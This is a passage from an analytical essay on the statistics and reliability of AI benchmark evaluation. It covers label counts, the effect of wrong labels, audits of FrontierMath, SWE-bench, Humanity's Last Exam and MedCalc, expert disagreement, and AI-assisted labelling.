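If the evaluator wants a fixed margin in percentage points, a better model needs fewer labels. A standard error of 1.5 points takes 400 labels at a true score of 90% but only 44 at 99%. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, though, a margin of 1.5 points is too coarse to tell it from a model that is wrong twice as often. The evaluator usually needs to know the error rate *e* to within some fraction of its value. For a standard error of one fifth of *e*,

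*n* = *e*(1 − *e*)/(0.2*e*)² = 25(1 − *e*)/*e*.

That is 225 labels at an error rate of 10% and 2,475 at 1%. The experts find roughly 25 wrong outputs in both cases, but when the model is better they have to read far more correct outputs to find them.

The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model makes a fifth fewer errors than an old one. In the first row, the two models' true scores are 90% and 92%.

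| Error rate | Labels to measure it to within a fifth | Labels per model to detect a fall of a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 475 | 6,700 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 35,000 |

The comparisons assume separate items for each model, and sharing items across models would considerably reduce the number needed. Even so, 2,475 labels at GDPval's rates cost about $213,000 and take 4,500 hours of expert time.

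A judge at Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit would reduce the 2,475 labels to about 1,240, still more than five times the number needed for the 90% model without a judge. The judge in the running example would save only about 160 labels.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

The expected value of the PPI estimate is the expected label. With enough data it therefore converges on the labellers' opinion of the model, which equals the true score only if the labellers are right. If they mislabel a share *w* of right outputs and the same share of wrong ones,

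measured score = *b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*)*w*.

With 3% of labels wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 95.1%. More verdicts, more labels or a better judge would only narrow the interval around 95.1%.

| True score | Measured score with 3% of labels wrong | Share of "wrong" outputs that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 22% |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% |
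| 99% | 96.1% | 75% |

Labelling mistakes are a minor problem for the 80% model, but they outnumber the real errors of the 98% model. Moving from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of real errors, but the measured error rate falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

Wrong labels also make good judges look bad. A perfect judge would disagree with 3% of these labels, and on the 98% model its τ would be only 1.6. An evaluator might conclude that the judge is mediocre and buy more of the same error-prone labels.

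The evaluator could correct for *w* in the same way that the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for a judge's errors, but she would have to know *w* very accurately. If she assumed that 2% of labels were wrong when 3% were, the corrected score for the 98% model would be 97%, which overstates its errors by half. Measuring *w* that accurately takes a more reliable set of labels.

### Audits of answer keys and tests

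Three per cent is optimistic for several of the benchmarks laboratories have relied on. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, had other mathematicians check each problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch fixed 135 and removed 12.

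Some of those corrections may have been minor, since the May notice counted only fatal errors, but the gap between 5% and 42% is still large. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a second reviewer who reads the solution without redoing the work can easily miss a mistake.

Tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, the source of labels for Li's main study of coding agents, contains 500 programming problems that passed a screening in which three engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the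 problem description never mentioned, so a working fix failed unless the model chose the same name.

The 59.4% comes from problems that models fail, where flawed tests should be more common, so it is not a rate for the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed.

The flaws lowered some models' scores more than others. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In at least one of these, the model's reasoning included information from the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. If one model's training data included the hidden requirements and another's didn't, wrong labels can reverse their ranking.

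OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports one person's audit of the entire set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

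The best score on those 731 tasks had risen to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Lax tests would explain some of those passes and memorised solutions some of the rest, but neither kind of pass shows that the model could solve the task itself.

### When most apparent failures are the benchmark's

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check every question and, as a cross-check, had AI models attempt each one eight times. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. After the corrections, models' scores on the text-only questions rose by roughly 8 to 12 points. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose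 models are among those tested, but other developers' models gained about as much.

The reviewers could not settle the remaining 689 questions, 28% of the total. Some needed outside references, unstated assumptions or expertise that the reviewers lacked, and on others the experts continued to disagree. An evaluator cannot get ground-truth labels for these questions by paying the experts she has more money.

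More specialised reviewers can do better. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) assigned physics questions to faculty members and graduate researchers in the relevant subfield. These physicists reviewed the 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam on which graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. Across six physics benchmarks, only 19 of 308 audited errors were the model's.

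Some of the graders' mistakes were elementary. On PHYBench, a rule-based program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number. After Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions and regraded the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 32% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. The team had no access to CritPt's official solutions, so they derived their own. They left 14 of the 70 challenges unaudited, partly because none of them had the right expertise.

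These corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists audited only questions that the model had apparently failed, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right.

How well rechecking only the apparent failures works depends on the kind of labelling mistakes. Suppose a model gets 98% of 1,000 outputs right and 3% of the labels are wrong at random. About 49 outputs are then marked incorrect. Rechecking those 49 perfectly restores the 29 that were correct and gives a score of 98.1%, close to the true 98%, without anyone rereading the other 951. But if the model's mistakes are subtle and the labellers pass a quarter of its 20 incorrect outputs, the recheck misses those five and the score is 98.5%. Rechecking apparent failures is a sensible first step that takes little work, but an evaluator should also recheck a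 random sample of the passes.

### Expert time and expert disagreement

When a task has no definite answer, the main difficulty in labeling it is that experts disagree. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business specialists wrote 413 management problems and graded the answers of six leading models. Two specialists graded each set of six answers, and each spent about five hours on it, or about 50 minutes per answer. The grading took more than 4,000 hours in all.

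The correlation between two specialists' scores for the same answer was still only 0.29, though it was 0.52 for checklists of specific requirements. When they ranked the six answers, their rank correlation was 0.34, so they put about two-thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order. GDPval's experts agreed only slightly more often, at 71%.

Averaging can reduce this noise. If two graders' scores have a correlation of *r*, the share of the variance in the average of *k* graders that reflects the answers rather than the graders is

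*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Raising this share to 80% takes ten graders per answer when *r* = 0.29 and four when *r* = 0.52. Ten graders would spend more than eight hours on one answer. This is worthwhile only if the evaluator needs a reliable label for each answer. For ranking whole models, it is better to have a few graders look at more answers. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 problems were enough to separate all six models.

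An AI judge agreed with individual specialists better than the specialists agreed with one another, with rank correlations of about 0.5. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores. That is unconvincing because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't raise it except by breaking ties. More likely, the judge's scores contain less random noise than one person's. They could still contain a consistent error, and adding graders would not remove an error that all of them share.

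Experts also disagree more when they grade the reasoning behind an answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) collected 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Two sets of labels agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether the final answer was right, but in only 79.3% on whether the solution contained an error. According to the final labels, 24 of the 154 solutions with a right answer contained faulty reasoning. One author decided the label for 16 of those 24.

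Trustworthy labels for research mathematics require something like journal refereeing. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems attempted ten hard problems in the second batch of a test called First Proof. Two or three referees read the answers to each problem and graded them from essentially flawless to rejected. These grades are probably as trustworthy as labels for new proofs get, but nobody could collect 2,475 of them for each model.

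The factor-of-two limit also applies to cheaper human labelers, such as crowdworkers and non-specialists, and the actual saving may be much smaller. If non-specialists agree with the truth 90% of the time and the model is right 98% of the time, the formulas imply that non-specialists can replace at most 15% of the reliable labels.

The same arithmetic applies to experts once a model outperforms them. If expert labels agree with those from a more reliable source on 95% of the 98%-accurate model's answers, they could replace at most 27% of that source's labels. If no such source exists, the evaluator can't measure the experts' bias, and every method in this field can again estimate only the experts' opinion.

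### Evaluation without expert labels

When experts can't grade an output reliably, an evaluator can look for tasks whose answers can be checked without expert judgment. Formal proofs are the clearest example because software can check them, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly. Specialists may make mistakes in that step, since FrontierMath needed corrections even though its problems were written by specialists and had passed peer review. Formal proof also covers little outside mathematics and some kinds of software, so a high score on formal proofs is weak evidence about a model's legal or medical work.

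For some questions, such as whether a drug trial will succeed or how an election will turn out, the evaluator can get a label by waiting for the result. These labels don't depend on expert opinion, but each one carries little information, because a single outcome often favors the worse forecast. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always predicts 70% while another always predicts 75%. Under the usual squared-error score, the evaluator needs about 2,600 resolved questions for an 80% chance of showing that the first model is better. Newer models may well have replaced both before that many questions resolve.

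Models can also be tested on problems that no expert has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that mathematicians proposed and that had resisted serious attempts. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution, so the approach relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. Solving one of these problems is strong evidence of ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the problem may be far out of reach for everyone. A handful of successes also can't be used to estimate how often the model is right on ordinary work.

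Results on closed questions also do not predict success on open ones. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of the same kind had succeeded in mathematics, but these agents solved none of the physics problems completely.

Consistency checks require no labels. The evaluator asks a model related questions whose answers must fit together, and counts the contradictions. For example, a chess program should give the same evaluation to two positions that are equivalent under the rules. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed these checks in 2023 for models that may be better than any human grader, and applied them to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions.

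Consistency checks can rule out a claim that a model is almost perfectly accurate, but they can't support one. If a model answers two wordings of the same yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of the answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. If this happens for 4% of pairs, the model's error rate is at least 2%. The rate could be as high as 98%, because the model may have given the same wrong answer to both wordings of every other question.

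Agreement between different models is not a substitute for labels either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. An automated check of about 1,000 such questions found the key wrong in 24% of cases and right in 65%. The disagreement was a useful reason to recheck a question, but replacing the key's answer with the models' answer each time would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

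### Cheaper labels with AI assistance

Optimists can fairly point out that AI systems helped the audits find the flaws. OpenAI argues that evaluation flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago, because models can inspect many prompts, tests and failed attempts in depth. Epoch's experience supports this. The AI-assisted review led to corrections in 42% of problems, while the earlier second reviews had found errors in about 5%.

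The saving in expert time can be large as well. On SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, which took 61% fewer reviews than covering all 731 would have. They judged 87% of the flagged tasks broken, so little of their time went to sound tasks. How many broken tasks the filter missed is unknown, because the engineers never saw the other 445. Reviewing a random sample of 60 of those would have given a rough estimate. If all 60 were sound, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

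Labels made with an AI assistant may inherit its errors. MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, carries this risk because its makers used a language model to help produce the labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of the benchmark's 1,047 test questions by five copies of an AI agent. At least four of the five copies flagged the label as suspicious on 279 questions (26.6%). The mistakes included misreading facts in a patient's notes and combining them wrongly. Physicians confirmed the error in all seven cases of a small check, but most of the 279 flags rest only on the AI agent's judgment.

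Inherited errors are worse than random ones because they tend to favour the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 outputs. An assistant recommends passing 20 of those, and the expert, who sees these recommendations, overrules only 10. The labels give the model 97% when its true score is 96%. If the assistant also serves as the judge and never fails a correct output, its verdicts give 98%. PPI estimates the judge's bias by comparing those verdicts with the assisted labels, so it finds a bias of one point instead of two and removes only half of the judge's error.

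Experts may be less influenced by AI output if they see it only after making their own judgment. OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the AI analysis. Ansari and colleagues' auditors had the model's response alongside the reference answer, which may have made them more likely to side with the model, although on CritPt they derived the solutions themselves.

An evaluator can also measure how much the assistant sways the experts by having them label a random subset without it. She then uses those labels to correct the assisted ones, as she would correct a weaker judge's verdicts. In the example above, about 155 unassisted labels combined with plentiful assisted ones would be as precise as 600 unassisted labels alone. This reduction of nearly three-quarters is possible because the assisted labels contain a quarter as many errors as the model's outputs. The method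 depends on experts catching the ten mistakes when working alone that they miss with the assistant's help. If the mistakes are too subtle for them either way, the two sets of labels will agree and the estimate will stay at 97%.
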